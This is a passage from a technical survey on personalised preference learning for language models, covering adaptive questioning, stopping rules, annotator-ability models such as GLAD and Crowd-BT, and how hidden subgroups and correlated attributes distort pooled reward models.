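Lee and colleagues represent each user as a probability distribution and compare it with a set of preference styles learned from all users. On PersonalLLM, their method predicted 95.1 per cent of new users' choices, almost the same share as for users in the training data. These results suggest that adding a similar model of the population to PReF would probably improve its first predictions for each user and reduce the benefit of choosing questions carefully.

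Both papers compare their rules with random questions, which are easy to beat. A psychometrician would also want a comparison with a good fixed test. If preferences follow a normal distribution and answers are linear in them with constant noise, the remaining uncertainty depends on the questions asked, not the answers, so the best list of questions is the same for everyone. In the Bradley-Terry model, the answers matter only through p(1 − p), which changes slowly near even odds. This is why either answer to the first question in the brevity and warmth example led to the same second question.

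Much of PReF's advantage could therefore come from well-designed questions, with little need to adapt them to the user. The natural first version of such a product would be a fixed list of 15 pairs that covers all the features. Developers could check every pair in advance, and having all users answer the same pairs would provide the overlap needed for calibration.

### When to stop

PReF's volunteers all answered 15 questions before the evaluation, and CAPE's users all answered five. Stopping as soon as the estimate of a user's preferences is good enough would let users with simple tastes answer fewer questions.

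When there are several weights, the usual threshold on the standard error can take many questions to reach. Suppose each weight starts with a standard deviation of 1, and the system stops once all of them are below 0.5. Each weight's precision must then rise from 1 to more than 4. If a good question adds 0.8 to the precision of one weight, each weight needs four questions. Two features would take eight questions, and the eight features that PReF used for Attributes would take 32.

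The rule also requires a trustworthy standard error. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, Bayesian Pairwise Merging, that estimates a user's weights and the uncertainty in them. It starts with a library of models, each fine-tuned for one quality, such as imagery or coherence in stories. The user compares pairs of responses, and the method works out which weights are plausible given the choices. It then averages the models' parameters, giving more weight to those tuned for qualities the user values.

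The method's model of a choice is

P(first preferred to second) = σ(w · d / τ)

Here w contains the weights, which can't be negative and add up to 1, and d contains the differences between the two responses, scaled so that the largest is 1. The lower the temperature τ, the more consistently the user's choices follow the weights. Shen, Wu and colleagues summarise the uncertainty by dividing the average standard deviation of the weights by its value before the first answer. This ratio starts at 1, and a developer could stop asking questions when it reaches, say, 0.5.

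In simulated choices that followed the method's own assumptions, its 90 per cent intervals contained the true value of w/τ 88.9 per cent of the time after 10 comparisons and 89.2 per cent after 25, very close to the intended rate. A common alternative is to find the single most probable set of weights and repeat the estimate on resampled data. After 10 comparisons, this gave intervals about a seventh as wide, which contained the true value only 8 per cent of the time, so a stopping rule based on them would end the test far too early.

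However, intervals based only on the prior, ignoring the user's answers, were just as reliable and slightly narrower. In further simulations with up to 100 comparisons, the intervals for the weights were still 92 to 100 per cent as wide as before the first answer. They reflected the uncertainty accurately, but a rule that stopped only when their width had halved would not have stopped within 100 comparisons.

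A rough calculation for the story-writing task shows why. The task has 16 weights that add up to 1, and the prior gives each a standard deviation of about 0.06, or a precision of nearly 290. At a temperature of 2, the middle of the prior's range, users under the model pick the option they prefer only 62 per cent of the time, even when their preference is clearest. Each answer then adds at most 0.06 to a weight's precision, so 100 answers add at most about 6. The pairs came from a fixed set, but choosing them adaptively could not have made up such a large difference.

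With so little information from the user, the intervals depend mostly on the prior. When Shen, Wu and colleagues used a prior twice as concentrated as it should have been, coverage fell to between 71 and 77 per cent. A developer who wants reliable intervals for new users therefore has to know how much people's weights vary, which again has to come from calibration.

The responses improved long before the intervals narrowed. Models based on only 10 comparisons did better than an equal mixture of the library in all three tasks. With 100 comparisons, the simulated users preferred the personalised model in 92 per cent of decided cases for radiology summaries, 77 per cent for image captions and 64 per cent for stories. Moving the weights in roughly the right direction was enough to improve the responses, even though many other weights would have fitted the choices about as well.

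This favours a stopping rule based on the decision the system must make, like the one in the nursing exam. Suppose a user's brevity weight is 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.6, and the system has to choose between a short response and a long one that are otherwise alike. There is a 98 per cent chance that the weight is positive, so the system can give the short response without further questions. If the next request depends on warmth, and the user's warmth weight is 0.1 with the same standard deviation, the chance is only 57 per cent and another question may be worthwhile. The test would have no fixed end, and the system would ask a question whenever a request depended on something it hadn't yet learned.

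Such a rule needs accurate probabilities for choices rather than narrow intervals for weights. Developers can check these probabilities against real answers. Lee and colleagues measured the average gap between predicted probabilities and how often the predictions came true. On PRISM, the gap was 0.027 for their method and 0.084 for a single shared reward model. On one version of a summarisation dataset, however, their method had a slightly larger gap (0.122 against 0.116).

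## Annotator ability and minority taste

A shared reward model combines votes from many annotators, some of whom judge more carefully than others. Several methods therefore estimate each annotator's ability and give more weight to votes from those with higher estimates. These methods usually measure ability by agreement with other people, so someone with unusual taste can get the same low estimate as someone who isn't paying attention.

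### What a weaker annotator's vote is worth

Let β be an annotator's ability, the multiplier that appeared as θ in the ability model:

P(first preferred to second) = σ(β(r₁ − r₂))

The result for a Rasch item tells us how much one vote reveals about the score gap, Δ = r₁ − r₂.

1. Let s = βΔ. The chance of preferring the first response is p = σ(s), so one vote provides p(1 − p) units of information about s.

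2. A small change in Δ changes s by β times as much. Differentiating the log-probability twice with respect to Δ therefore brings out β twice:

 I(Δ) = β²p(1 − p)

Near even odds, p(1 − p) stays close to 0.25 whatever the annotator's ability β, so halving β leaves a quarter of the information and we need four times as many votes. For example, if one response leads another by 0.5 points, a majority vote that picks it 95 per cent of the time needs about 42 votes from annotators with an ability of 1, or about 172 from annotators with an ability of 0.5. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves a lower limit on the number of votes needed, however they are used. In this example the limits are 14 and 53 votes, again a ratio of about four.

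The fourfold rule doesn't hold for pairs in which one response is much better. At a gap of 4 points, a vote from the more able annotator provides 0.018 units, compared with 0.026 from the weaker annotator. The more able annotator picks the better response 98 per cent of the time, so their votes barely help distinguish a gap of 4 points from a gap of 5.

### From image labels to pairs of responses

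*Whose Vote Should Count More* (Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, 2009) already used the multiplier for image labelling. In its model, GLAD, the log-odds of a correct label equal the labeller's ability times the easiness of the image. An image with an easiness of zero is so ambiguous that even the best labeller is right only half the time. The ability model for comparisons has the same form if we treat the higher-scoring response as the correct answer and the size of the score gap as the easiness.

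GLAD needs no answer key. It starts with a guess at the abilities and easiness values and uses it to calculate the probability of each possible true label. It then adjusts those guesses to fit the probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates converge.

In one test, 20 online workers judged whether each of 160 photographs showed a smile of real enjoyment, which involves the muscles around the eyes. Two certified experts supplied the correct answers. The majority vote matched the experts on 72 per cent of the images and GLAD on 78 per cent. Some workers in the minority were evidently better judges than the majority, and GLAD could identify them.

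A negative ability in GLAD means a worker can tell the two categories apart but gives the wrong label, "either maliciously or because of a consistent misunderstanding". The model reverses such a worker's labels, which corrects them if the worker has confused the names of the two kinds of smile.

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, brought annotator quality into the Bradley-Terry model. Their method, Crowd-BT, gives each annotator a probability η of agreeing with the true preference. If p is the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability, then

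P(first preferred to second) = ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p)

An annotator with η = 1 follows the Bradley-Terry model, one with η = 0.5 chooses at random, and one with η = 0 reverses every preference. At even odds, a vote provides (2η − 1)²/4 units of information, so η = 0.75 gives as much information as β = 0.5.

The two models differ when the score gap is large. An annotator who picks the better response 62 per cent of the time when the gap is one point fits either β = 0.5 in the multiplier model or η = 0.765 in Crowd-BT. When the gap is four points, the multiplier model predicts that the same annotator will be right 88 per cent of the time, and Crowd-BT predicts 76 per cent. The multiplier model suits people who miss small differences, while Crowd-BT suits people who sometimes click without reading.

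Crowd-BT chooses both the pair and the annotator. It estimates how much each possible answer would change the scores and the annotator's estimated quality, and an adjustable weight sets how much the change in estimated quality counts. When Chen and colleagues set that weight to zero in a simulation, accuracy rose quickly and then fell, because the method kept sending pairs to bad annotators it had never checked.

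They also tested Crowd-BT on 12,728 human comparisons of how hard two documents were to read, from 624 annotators. It put 69.8 per cent of document pairs in the right order, compared with 68.2 per cent for the plain Bradley-Terry model and 68.6 per cent for an earlier model that works much like the multiplier. The annotators were mostly good at this task, which left little to gain from weighting them. Adaptive selection reached 90 per cent of the best accuracy for 3 per cent of the labelling cost. Since a random order would get 50 per cent of the pairs right, this was about two-thirds of the best result's improvement over chance.

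*am-ELO* applies the multiplier to votes on AI models. In its main experiment, Liu and colleagues kept only annotators with at least 50 votes, which left 42 people and 4,321 votes from a dataset of 33,000. The ordinary model gave a randomly chosen win a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen loss 75.0 per cent of the time. Adding annotator abilities raised this only slightly, to 75.8 per cent. Most of the dataset's votes came from people who had voted too rarely for the method to assess them.

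Liu and colleagues describe annotators with negative ability as "anomalous" and suggest they may be voting inconsistently or arbitrarily. Their framework warns or excludes such annotators, and they propose rewarding the others in proportion to their ability. But under the model, someone who votes arbitrarily has an ability near zero, and an annotator with an ability of −1 is exactly as predictable as one with an ability of 1.

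Liu and colleagues simulated anomalous annotators by reversing or randomising real votes or turning them into ties. The method detected these annotators with a score of at least 90 per cent on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms. This shows that the method can find altered votes, but not that real people with negative estimates are careless.

### Ability and the use of a rating scale

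When people give ratings instead of choosing between responses, they also differ in how they use the scale. Suppose Anna rates two responses 60 and 80, and Ben rates them 35 and 45. Ben is more severe and uses a narrower range, but both prefer the second response.

Neither habit means that an annotator lacks ability. If Anna's ratings of the same response typically vary by 8 points from one day to the next and Ben's by 2, then her 20-point gap between the two responses is 2.5 times her day-to-day variation, while his 10-point gap is 5 times his. Ben is therefore the more reliable judge, even though his ratings are closer together.

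Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for these habits by fitting a line for each person:

rating = slope × reward model's score + offset

The offset measures a person's severity, and the slope measures how widely they spread their ratings. With only a few ratings per person, both estimates are noisy, so the method pulls them towards the population average, more strongly when an estimate is less certain.

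Giving each of 1,394 people in PRISM their own line, instead of one line for everybody, cut the typical error in predicting a rating on the 0 to 100 scale from 25.5 points to 23.3, or by 8.6 per cent. The accuracy of predicting which of two responses a person preferred stayed at 68.3 per cent. Raj proves that this accuracy cannot change if the slopes are positive, because a rising line never changes the order of two scores. Part of the improvement in predicting ratings remained when the reward model's scores were shuffled, so that part came from the offsets alone, and the slopes added less.

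Correcting for severity and scale use is therefore useful for predicting ratings or comparing their sizes. It can't identify which annotators make better choices.

### Six datasets with correct answers

Wullschleger and colleagues provide the best recent evidence on estimating ability without an answer key. They fitted the one-, two- and three-parameter models to six datasets twice, once with only the annotators' labels and once with the true labels as well. If the two fits agree, the annotators' labels were enough to estimate ability.

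Ability estimates passed this test in all three models on every dataset except CIFAR10N, a set of photographs with only three labels per image. Difficulty estimates agreed less consistently. Discrimination was harder to recover, and the guessing parameter was the hardest. A developer can therefore trust such a model's ranking of annotators more than its estimates of item parameters. This is a problem for adaptive testing, which uses those estimates to choose items.

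They also used the models to infer the true labels. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which penalise both missed and wrongly assigned labels. The last column shows the best item response model for each dataset.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Best other method | Best item response model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalike animals | 81.15 | 84.29 | 84.58 |
| Music genres | 69.35 | 79.79 | 79.56 |
| Film reviews | 88.91 | 91.75 | 91.84 |
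| Whether one text implies another | 91.67 | 92.91 | 93.05 |
| Photographs, about 51 labels each | 99.25 | 99.29 | 99.28 |
| Photographs, 3 labels each | 91.16 | 91.17 | 91.51 |

Item response models came first on four of the six datasets, but never by more than 0.34 points. Accounting for annotators mattered much more than the choice of model. On music genres, several methods beat majority vote by about ten points.

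All six tasks had correct answers that experts had confirmed independently of the annotators, so an annotator who often disagreed with the inferred labels was probably making mistakes. The test also needed the true labels for its second fit, so with preferences there would be nothing to compare the first fit with.

### From disagreement to low ability

The case for giving dissenting annotators less weight rests on an argument with three premises and two conclusions:

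1. In every pair, one response is truly better.
2. The annotators' combined votes show which one it is.
3. Each annotator has a single ability that applies to all pairs.
4. An annotator who often disagrees with the combined ranking therefore has low ability.
5. Votes from annotators with low ability should count for less.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, use a version of this argument to train language models. They assume that every comparison has a hidden true preference, which may be a tie, and estimate how often each annotator reports it correctly. They then train with direct preference optimisation, weighting each pair by how strongly the reliable annotators agree. The weight runs from 0.5 for an even split to nearly 1 for a unanimous vote.

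Giving contested pairs less weight is reasonable whether people disagree because of mistakes or taste, since in both cases there is little reason to push the model strongly towards one response. The reliability scores are harder to defend because they treat disagreement as error. Huang and colleagues write that the hidden preference is only a way of combining votes and isn't meant to force one objectively correct answer. But an annotator who disagrees with it still gets a lower score and less influence.

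The assumption that one response is truly better holds for factual questions, such as when the Berlin Wall fell, but not for matters of taste, such as whether a reply should open with condolences. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier research on language data showing that people can disagree because a text is ambiguous, they interpret it differently, or they hold different values. If a group of annotators departs from the majority on the same items, a psychometrician would consider differential item functioning before concluding that the group lacks ability.

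Combined votes can also be wrong about facts, as in the smile experiment. GLAD improved on the majority there because the better judges tended to agree with one another across many images. People who share a taste also agree across many pairs, so a model based only on agreement can't distinguish a group of experts from a group with the same taste.

A single ability score can mix knowledge with taste, as in the earlier example of factual and tone pairs, even if the majority is right about every fact. In the worst case, the two cancel out. Suppose Clara judges 50 factual pairs and 50 style pairs, each with a one-point gap in the shared ranking. She agrees with the majority on 80 per cent of the factual pairs, but on only 20 per cent of the style pairs, because she likes plain answers and most people like elaborate ones. She would make the same choices if she saw the same pairs again.

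| | Factual pairs | Style pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Estimated ability | 1.39 | −1.39 | 0 |
| Information about the score gap per vote | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0 |

Clara agrees with the majority on 50 of the 100 pairs, so her estimated ability is zero. Someone who tossed a coin for every pair could expect the same estimate. The model would give no weight to any of Clara's votes, including 50 factual judgements that are as informative as those of any other annotator with 80 per cent agreement.

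Her answers are strong evidence that she isn't choosing at random. They are more than 200 million times as probable under a model with separate abilities for facts and style as under a model with one ability. With only ten pairs of each kind and the same percentages, they would still be 47 times as probable.

Ignoring Clara also distorts the scores for style. If 70 per cent of annotators prefer an elaborate response and 30 per cent prefer a plain one, the Bradley-Terry gap between the two is 0.85 points. Excluding the 30 per cent makes the remaining vote unanimous, and then only a prior or a penalty on large scores keeps the gap finite. Reversing the minority's votes, as GLAD and Crowd-BT do for annotators who usually disagree, has the same result. That correction made sense for a worker who had mixed up two labels, but here it would count a vote for a plain answer as a vote for an elaborate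 one.

A developer who wants one model for everybody may reasonably decide to follow the majority's taste. That decision is about whom to serve, and it doesn't justify discarding what Clara knows about history.

### Gold items, repeats and separate abilities

Defenders of ability models can reply that developers don't have to rely on agreement alone. Developers can include items with known answers (gold items), show some items twice, or estimate a separate ability for each subject.

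Gold items, whose labels are known, make it possible to estimate annotators' ability without relying on the majority. GLAD can hold these labels fixed while it estimates everything else. In one of Crowd-BT's simulations, annotators agreed with the true preference only a third of the time on average. The method ordered 11 per cent of pairs correctly when it started by assuming that every annotator was perfect, and 90 per cent when it started from each annotator's results on five gold pairs.

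Five gold pairs are enough to start the estimation but too few to judge an annotator. If the pass mark is four out of five, someone choosing at random passes 19 per cent of the time, and someone who is right 80 per cent of the time fails 26 per cent of the time. With 20 gold pairs and a pass mark of 14, these figures fall to 6 and 9 per cent.

Clara would probably pass, so a developer could use gold items to exclude careless people and then count everyone else's votes equally. But gold items can't measure how well someone judges style, because questions of style have no known answers. Chen and colleagues suggest that a developer without experts could treat a pair as gold if more than ten people have judged it and at least 90 per cent agree. For matters of taste, this would again score annotators by whether they agree with the majority.

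Repeating items measures an annotator's consistency without an answer key. If an annotator independently chooses one response with probability q each time, the two answers match with probability q² + (1 − q)². This is 50 per cent for random choice (q = 0.5), 68 per cent for q = 0.8 and 90 per cent for q = 0.95. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) similarly uses annotators' inconsistency as one check on whether their answers reflect real preferences.

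Clara would do well on repeated items, but so would someone who believes that the Berlin Wall fell in 1991, or who always picks the longer response without reading it. People may also remember their first answer and repeat it. A careful annotator will sometimes change their mind about two responses that are equally good, so the responses in each repeated pair need to differ clearly in quality.

Estimating a separate ability for each subject would solve Clara's problem most directly, but each estimate needs its own data. Suppose an annotator has judged 100 pairs with one-point gaps and agrees with the ranking 80 per cent of the time. If we know the scores, the standard error of a single ability is 0.25. Dividing the votes equally among five subjects raises it to 0.56. Someone also has to assign each pair to a subject, and many pairs differ in both accuracy and style.

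The name "ability" is also misleading, because Clara's separate "ability" for style would be −1.39, which just means that she prefers plain answers. The developer is then using a model with several taste dimensions and should interpret her estimate as a preference.

### A small difference or a hidden one

Ability varies between people, but the attention that people give can also vary between pairs. One response may contain a subtle error that most annotators overlook. Xing models this by letting β depend on the pair. A vote can then split almost evenly for two different reasons:

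- The responses are almost equally good. With a gap of 0.2 and an attention of 1, the better response wins σ(0.2) = 55 per cent of the time.
- One response is much better, but people miss the difference. With a gap of 2 and an attention of 0.1, the better response again wins σ(0.2) = 55 per cent of the time.

Votes on this pair reveal only the product βΔ, so even a million votes couldn't distinguish the two cases. The Fisher information matrix for the gap and the attention shows the same thing:

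p(1 − p) × [β², βΔ; βΔ, Δ²]

The semicolon separates the matrix's two rows. The product of the diagonal entries, β²Δ², equals the product of the other two entries, so the determinant is zero. One combination of the gap and the attention therefore stays completely undetermined.

The ability model avoids this problem by assuming that each annotator's β is the same for every pair. Comparisons of the same responses by several annotators then determine the abilities and scores up to an arbitrary scale. If an annotator's attention varies between pairs, the assumption is wrong and the scores can be wrong too.

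Xing gives an example with three responses whose true scores are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. A beats each of the others 60 per cent of the time, because its advantages are hard to see. B's advantage over C is obvious, so B beats C 88 per cent of the time. The majority prefers the better response in every pair. But if each pair gets the same number of votes, the Bradley-Terry model gives B a score of 1.11, A 0.98 and C 0. It ranks B above A because B's big win over C counts for more than its narrow loss to A.

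Hidden differences also cause problems for entropy sampling, which tends to keep selecting noisy pairs. Better pair selection doesn't help unless people also examine the pairs more carefully.

Repeating the pair doesn't separate a small gap from low attention, because more votes only measure the product of the two more precisely. But repeats do show when an even split comes from stable differences between people, because half the annotators then always choose one response and half always choose the other. If everyone keeps changing their answer, the split comes from a small gap or low attention.

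Response times can add information that the votes lack. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true gap in closeness was known for each pair. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. A response time provided 0.035 bits of information about the size of the gap, while the choice itself provided almost none. Even 0.035 bits is very little, so a developer would need many response times to learn much.

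In the same experiment, the estimated multiplier ranged from 0.45 for one participant to 2.70 for another. When the odds were near even, one choice by the second person therefore gave about as much information as 36 choices by the first.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses response times to train a reward model. Some people answer more slowly than others, so the method compares times only within a group, such as one annotator's answers. It treats faster answers as stronger preferences and trains the model to give those pairs larger score gaps. In simulations, it matched the ordinary Bradley-Terry model with 61 to 83 per cent of the data. However, the simulated people answered faster when their preferences were stronger, as the method assumes, and the paper doesn't test the method on real response times.

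That pattern may not hold when differences are hidden, which isn't a problem when judging the angle of a bar. An annotator who overlooks a subtle error might choose quickly because nothing seems wrong, and the method would record a strong preference. Another might suspect an error and search for a long time without finding it, which would look like a close decision.

Developers could test this more directly by changing how much annotators notice. They could give some annotators more time, or point out where the responses differ, and compare their votes with those of annotators who saw the pair without help. In the earlier example, if the true gap were 2, raising attention from 0.1 to 1 would increase the better response's share of the votes from 55 to 88 per cent. If the gap were 0.2, doubling attention from 1 to 2 would increase it only from 55 to 60 per cent.

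## Unidimensionality and preferences that need several scales

Clara's votes looked random because the ability model used one number to describe how she judged both facts and style. The model assumes unidimensionality, which means that one latent trait accounts for the systematic differences in people's answers. This assumption can fail for preferences even if everybody is perfectly consistent, and it can hold even if people disagree about every pair.

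### One number per person

In the logistic models, a set of comparisons is unidimensional if, for every person and every pair, the log-odds of preferring the first response have the form

log-odds = aθ + c

Here θ varies by person, and a and c vary by pair. Adding a second trait would change the right-hand side to a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + c. The ability model is unidimensional, and its a is the score gap. The Bradley-Terry model is stricter because it leaves out θ, so everyone has the same log-odds for a given pair.

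Transitivity means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A user who scores each response as twice its brevity plus its warmth has transitive preferences, because the scores put the responses in order. We still need two traits to describe how this user differs from others. Real people's preferences can also be intransitive. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, explain that this happens when different attributes dominate different comparisons, as when someone picks A over B for its accuracy, B over C for its tone and C over A for its brevity.

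Majority preferences can form a cycle even if each person's preferences are transitive. Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the last third rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two-thirds of the votes. The Bradley-Terry model gives all three responses the same score and predicts even odds for every pair. A single trait couldn't produce this cycle if people made no errors. Everyone who preferred A to B would lie on the same side of some point on the scale, so the majority would always agree with the median person, whose preferences are transitive.

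Preferences can be unidimensional even when people disagree. If everyone gives accuracy, warmth and brevity the same weights, one score per response is enough, however many attributes matter. If people differ only in how much they like brevity, a single trait can describe those differences, even when half of them love brevity and half hate it.

The number of traits a model needs also depends on which pairs of responses people compare. Mulder and van der Linden (2009), in *Multidimensional Adaptive Testing with Optimal Design Criteria for Item Selection*, show that a model with several traits reduces to a model with one if every item weighs the traits in the same proportions. For example, if every warmer response in a dataset is also longer by a fixed amount, the model can't separate a taste for warmth from a taste for length, so one trait is enough. It would need two traits for the same people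 if warmth and length varied separately across the pairs.

### Counting the dimensions

A common test of unidimensionality uses the correlations between people's answers to different pairs. Each eigenvalue of the correlation matrix measures how much of the variation lies in one independent direction, and with ten pairs the eigenvalues add up to 10.

If the answers to any two of the ten pairs have a correlation of 0.3, the largest eigenvalue is 3.7 and the other nine are 0.7, which suggests one trait. If the pairs form two groups of five, with correlations of 0.3 within each group and zero between them, two eigenvalues are 2.2 and the other eight are 0.7. Analysts look for the "elbow" where the eigenvalues stop falling steeply. Random noise also makes some eigenvalues larger than others, so analysts often compare them with eigenvalues from random data of the same size. With yes-or-no answers,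 one-sided pairs can't correlate strongly with evenly split ones, which can create a false extra dimension.

Another test is to fit models with one, two or more traits and see which best predicts answers left out of the fitting. Adding a trait never worsens the best fit to the answers used for fitting, so that fit can't show how many traits are needed.

Shenfeld and colleagues used both approaches on the version of PRISM in which GPT-4o played the participants. With 40 answers from each new user, adding base functions (the shared features in PReF) improved predictions, but the gains flattened beyond about six. The elbow in the eigenvalues was also at about six, so they suggest using it to choose the number of functions.

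This result does not show that people have six kinds of taste, because the answers came from a language model. Each extra function also adds a weight to estimate from the same 40 answers, so a seventh taste could exist but be too weak to justify another function. On the Attributes dataset, GPT-4 labelled some of the learned dimensions "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", much like the attributes that the researchers had built into the simulated users. The method can therefore recover built-in tastes, which is easier than finding those of real people.

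### Half want short answers

Suppose half the population gives brevity a weight of 2 and the other half gives it a weight of −2. They compare a short response with a long one that differs by one point on brevity and is otherwise equal. Each person chooses the response they prefer 88 per cent of the time. The short response therefore wins 0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 50 per cent of all votes, and a model that pools the votes gives brevity a weight of zero.

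When a pair differs in length, the odds are even, so p(1 − p) is at its maximum of 0.25. When a pair differs by one point on accuracy, 90 per cent of people choose the accurate response, so p(1 − p) is 0.09. Entropy sampling would therefore always select a question about length. If both weights start with a variance of 1 and we hold the probabilities fixed, D-optimal selection picks eight questions about length before its first about accuracy. It then alternates between the two, so about half the questions are still about length.

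After 100 answers about length, the estimate of the pooled weight is more precise, with its standard deviation down from 1 to 0.20. But the estimate stays near zero, although no person's weight is near zero, and the odds stay even however many more answers the developer buys. Training a language model on the resulting scores would not teach it to write short answers for one half of its users or long ones for the other.

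The same pair is excellent for identifying which group an individual user belongs to. Each answer multiplies the odds that the user belongs to one group by 7.4, so two matching answers turn even odds into 55 to 1. A developer who discards the annotators' identities loses this information.

When a population splits unevenly, pooling people's choices can favour the response with the lower average value. In an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), everyone values the first of two responses at 0.5. Ninety per cent of people value the second at 1, but the rest find it offensive and value it at −10. The second response wins 56 per cent of comparisons, so direct preference optimisation favours it, although its average value is −0.1, compared with 0.5 for the first. Comparing these averages assumes that a point means the same to both groups, which choices alone can't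 establish. *The Sign Estimator* describes a similar distortion, in which the usual way of pooling gives weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

Pooled rankings can also depend on which other responses are in the dataset. Suppose two groups of equal size value response A at 6 and 3, and response B at 1 and 9. B beats A very narrowly in direct comparisons. If the dataset also includes a response C that both groups value at 2, A beats C 86 per cent of the time, but B beats C only 63 per cent of the time because the first group likes B less than C. If all pairs appear equally often, A now ranks above B, although neither group has changed how it values A or B.

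### Three explanations for even odds

An even vote doesn't show that people disagree. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous choices between two options fit three explanations equally well:

- Everyone chooses at random.
- Half the people always choose one response and half always choose the other.
- Everyone considers the responses tied or incomparable, but the form makes them pick one.

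A developer should average out random answers, personalise the AI when people have lasting disagreements, and improve the question or add an "about equal" button when raters are forced to choose between answers they consider equal. No analysis of the anonymous votes can reliably distinguish these three cases.

For the lasting split, which repeated questions reveal, Saravanan and colleagues give an exact formula. For each person, take the chance of choosing the first response minus the chance of choosing the second, and let τ be the variance of this number across people. Then

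disagreement between two people − disagreement of one person with themselves = τ/2

In the brevity example, the number is 0.76 for half the people and −0.76 for the others, so τ is 0.58. Two randomly chosen people disagree 50 per cent of the time, while one person asked the same question twice gives different answers 21 per cent of the time. The difference is 29 percentage points, which is half of τ. If everybody chose at random, both rates would be 50 per cent.

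Such a check can work with few people. If we know that the vote is even, 16 people answering twice give an estimate of τ with a standard error of about 0.20, enough to distinguish this split from pure noise. The formula assumes that people answer afresh the second time, so the estimate would exaggerate the split if they repeated answers they remembered. Repeats also don't reveal ties, which people can report only if the form lets them decline to choose.

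### What a third option reveals

Hidden groups are a problem even with unlimited annotators. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, consider a population in which half the people have one set of weights and the rest have the opposite weights. Since σ(s) + σ(−s) = 1, the two options in every pair are equally likely to be chosen across the population. If each person judges only one pair, the data look the same as if everyone were indifferent between the options in every pair.

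A choice among three responses can separate the two cases. Suppose we add a medium response halfway between the short and the long one, and each step in length is worth 2 points to people who care about length. The table shows how often people would choose each response as the best under the standard extension of the Bradley-Terry model.

| Population | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half want short, half want long | 44% | 12% | 44% |
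| Nobody cares about length | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Every pair of these responses still gets even odds in both populations. But in the divided population, few people think the medium response is the best of the three.

Chidambaram and colleagues use an earlier result from econometrics to show that one such choice per person can identify the whole distribution of weights, if there are enough people, the features vary enough and responses are assigned independently of people's tastes. Many varied pairs per person would also work, but the number of pairs must grow with the number of weights.

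They tested the idea on simulated people with three personality types, two of them exact opposites. Each person made one choice, from either two or three phrases, and the method trained a separate language model for each type it inferred. With two phrases, the models predicted 52 and 55 per cent of the choices made by the two opposite types. With three, they predicted 58 per cent for both. Models trained on large datasets with the true types known reached 76 and 77 per cent, so the third option only partly solved the problem. Some of the improvement may also have come from the fact that any choice among three options gives more information than a choice between two.

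*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming separate types. In its model, the values people give to n items follow a joint normal distribution, and the correlations show which items appeal to the same people. The paper proves that pairwise choices can't determine these correlations, but best-of-three choices can.

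Pairwise comparisons don't give enough information to determine all the model's unknowns. With n items, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each gives one probability. Once the zero point and the unit are fixed, the model has n − 1 unknown averages and n(n − 1)/2 − 1 unknown variances and correlations, which is n − 2 more unknowns than probabilities. With ten items, there are 53 unknowns and 45 probabilities.

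They also ran simulations that predicted a person's choice between two items from the same person's ranking of four others. In one, all items were equally popular on average but strongly correlated. A model trained on pairs was right 50 per cent of the time, and one trained on best-of-three choices 79 per cent. A model that learned from each person's ratings was right 78 per cent of the time, so keeping track of who answered can be about as useful as adding a third option.

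The gains were much smaller with real people. In the most complete dataset, a survey in which every participant ranked the same kinds of sushi, the best-of-three model predicted 68 per cent of choices, against 66 per cent for a model without correlations. On jokes and films, the two models were within about a percentage point of each other. Average popularity evidently explained most of what could be predicted.

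Correlations still mattered when Cherapanamjeri and colleagues chose a menu of two kinds of sushi. The model without correlations selected fatty tuna and ordinary tuna. The correlated model selected ordinary tuna and sea urchin. Sea urchin divides opinion and appeals to people who care less for tuna, so more people found their favourite on the second menu. A developer who offers users several response styles faces the same kind of choice.

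Best-of-three data take more work to collect, however, because annotators have to read three responses instead of two. The number of choices needed also grows with the square of the number of items. For 100 items and an error of 0.1, it is on the order of a million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A model with a few shared features has far fewer correlations to estimate.

### Attributes that rise together

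Attributes of the responses can also be correlated, which makes it hard to tell which of them people care about. If truthful responses usually also follow instructions well, most choices are consistent with caring about either attribute. Only pairs in which one response is more truthful and the other follows instructions better can distinguish the two explanations, and a short calculation shows how rare these pairs are.

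1. Let X and Y be the differences between two responses on the two attributes. Suppose they follow a joint normal distribution with means of 0, variances of 1 and a correlation of ρ.
2. Write X = Z₁ and Y = ρZ₁ + √(1 − ρ²)Z₂, where Z₁ and Z₂ are independent. The point (Z₁, Z₂) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin.
3. X and Y measure how far this point lies along two axes. The angle between the axes is φ, where cos φ = ρ.
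4. X and Y have opposite signs if the point falls in one of two wedges, each with an angle of φ. Their share of the full circle is

 2φ/2π = arccos(ρ)/π = 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, tested how much such correlations matter. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores responses on several attributes, and generated choices from a reward that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction following at three quarters. They then trained ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models on sets of response pairs with different correlations between the two attributes. The next table combines the formula with their results, and its last column covers test pairs in which the attributes were negatively correlated.

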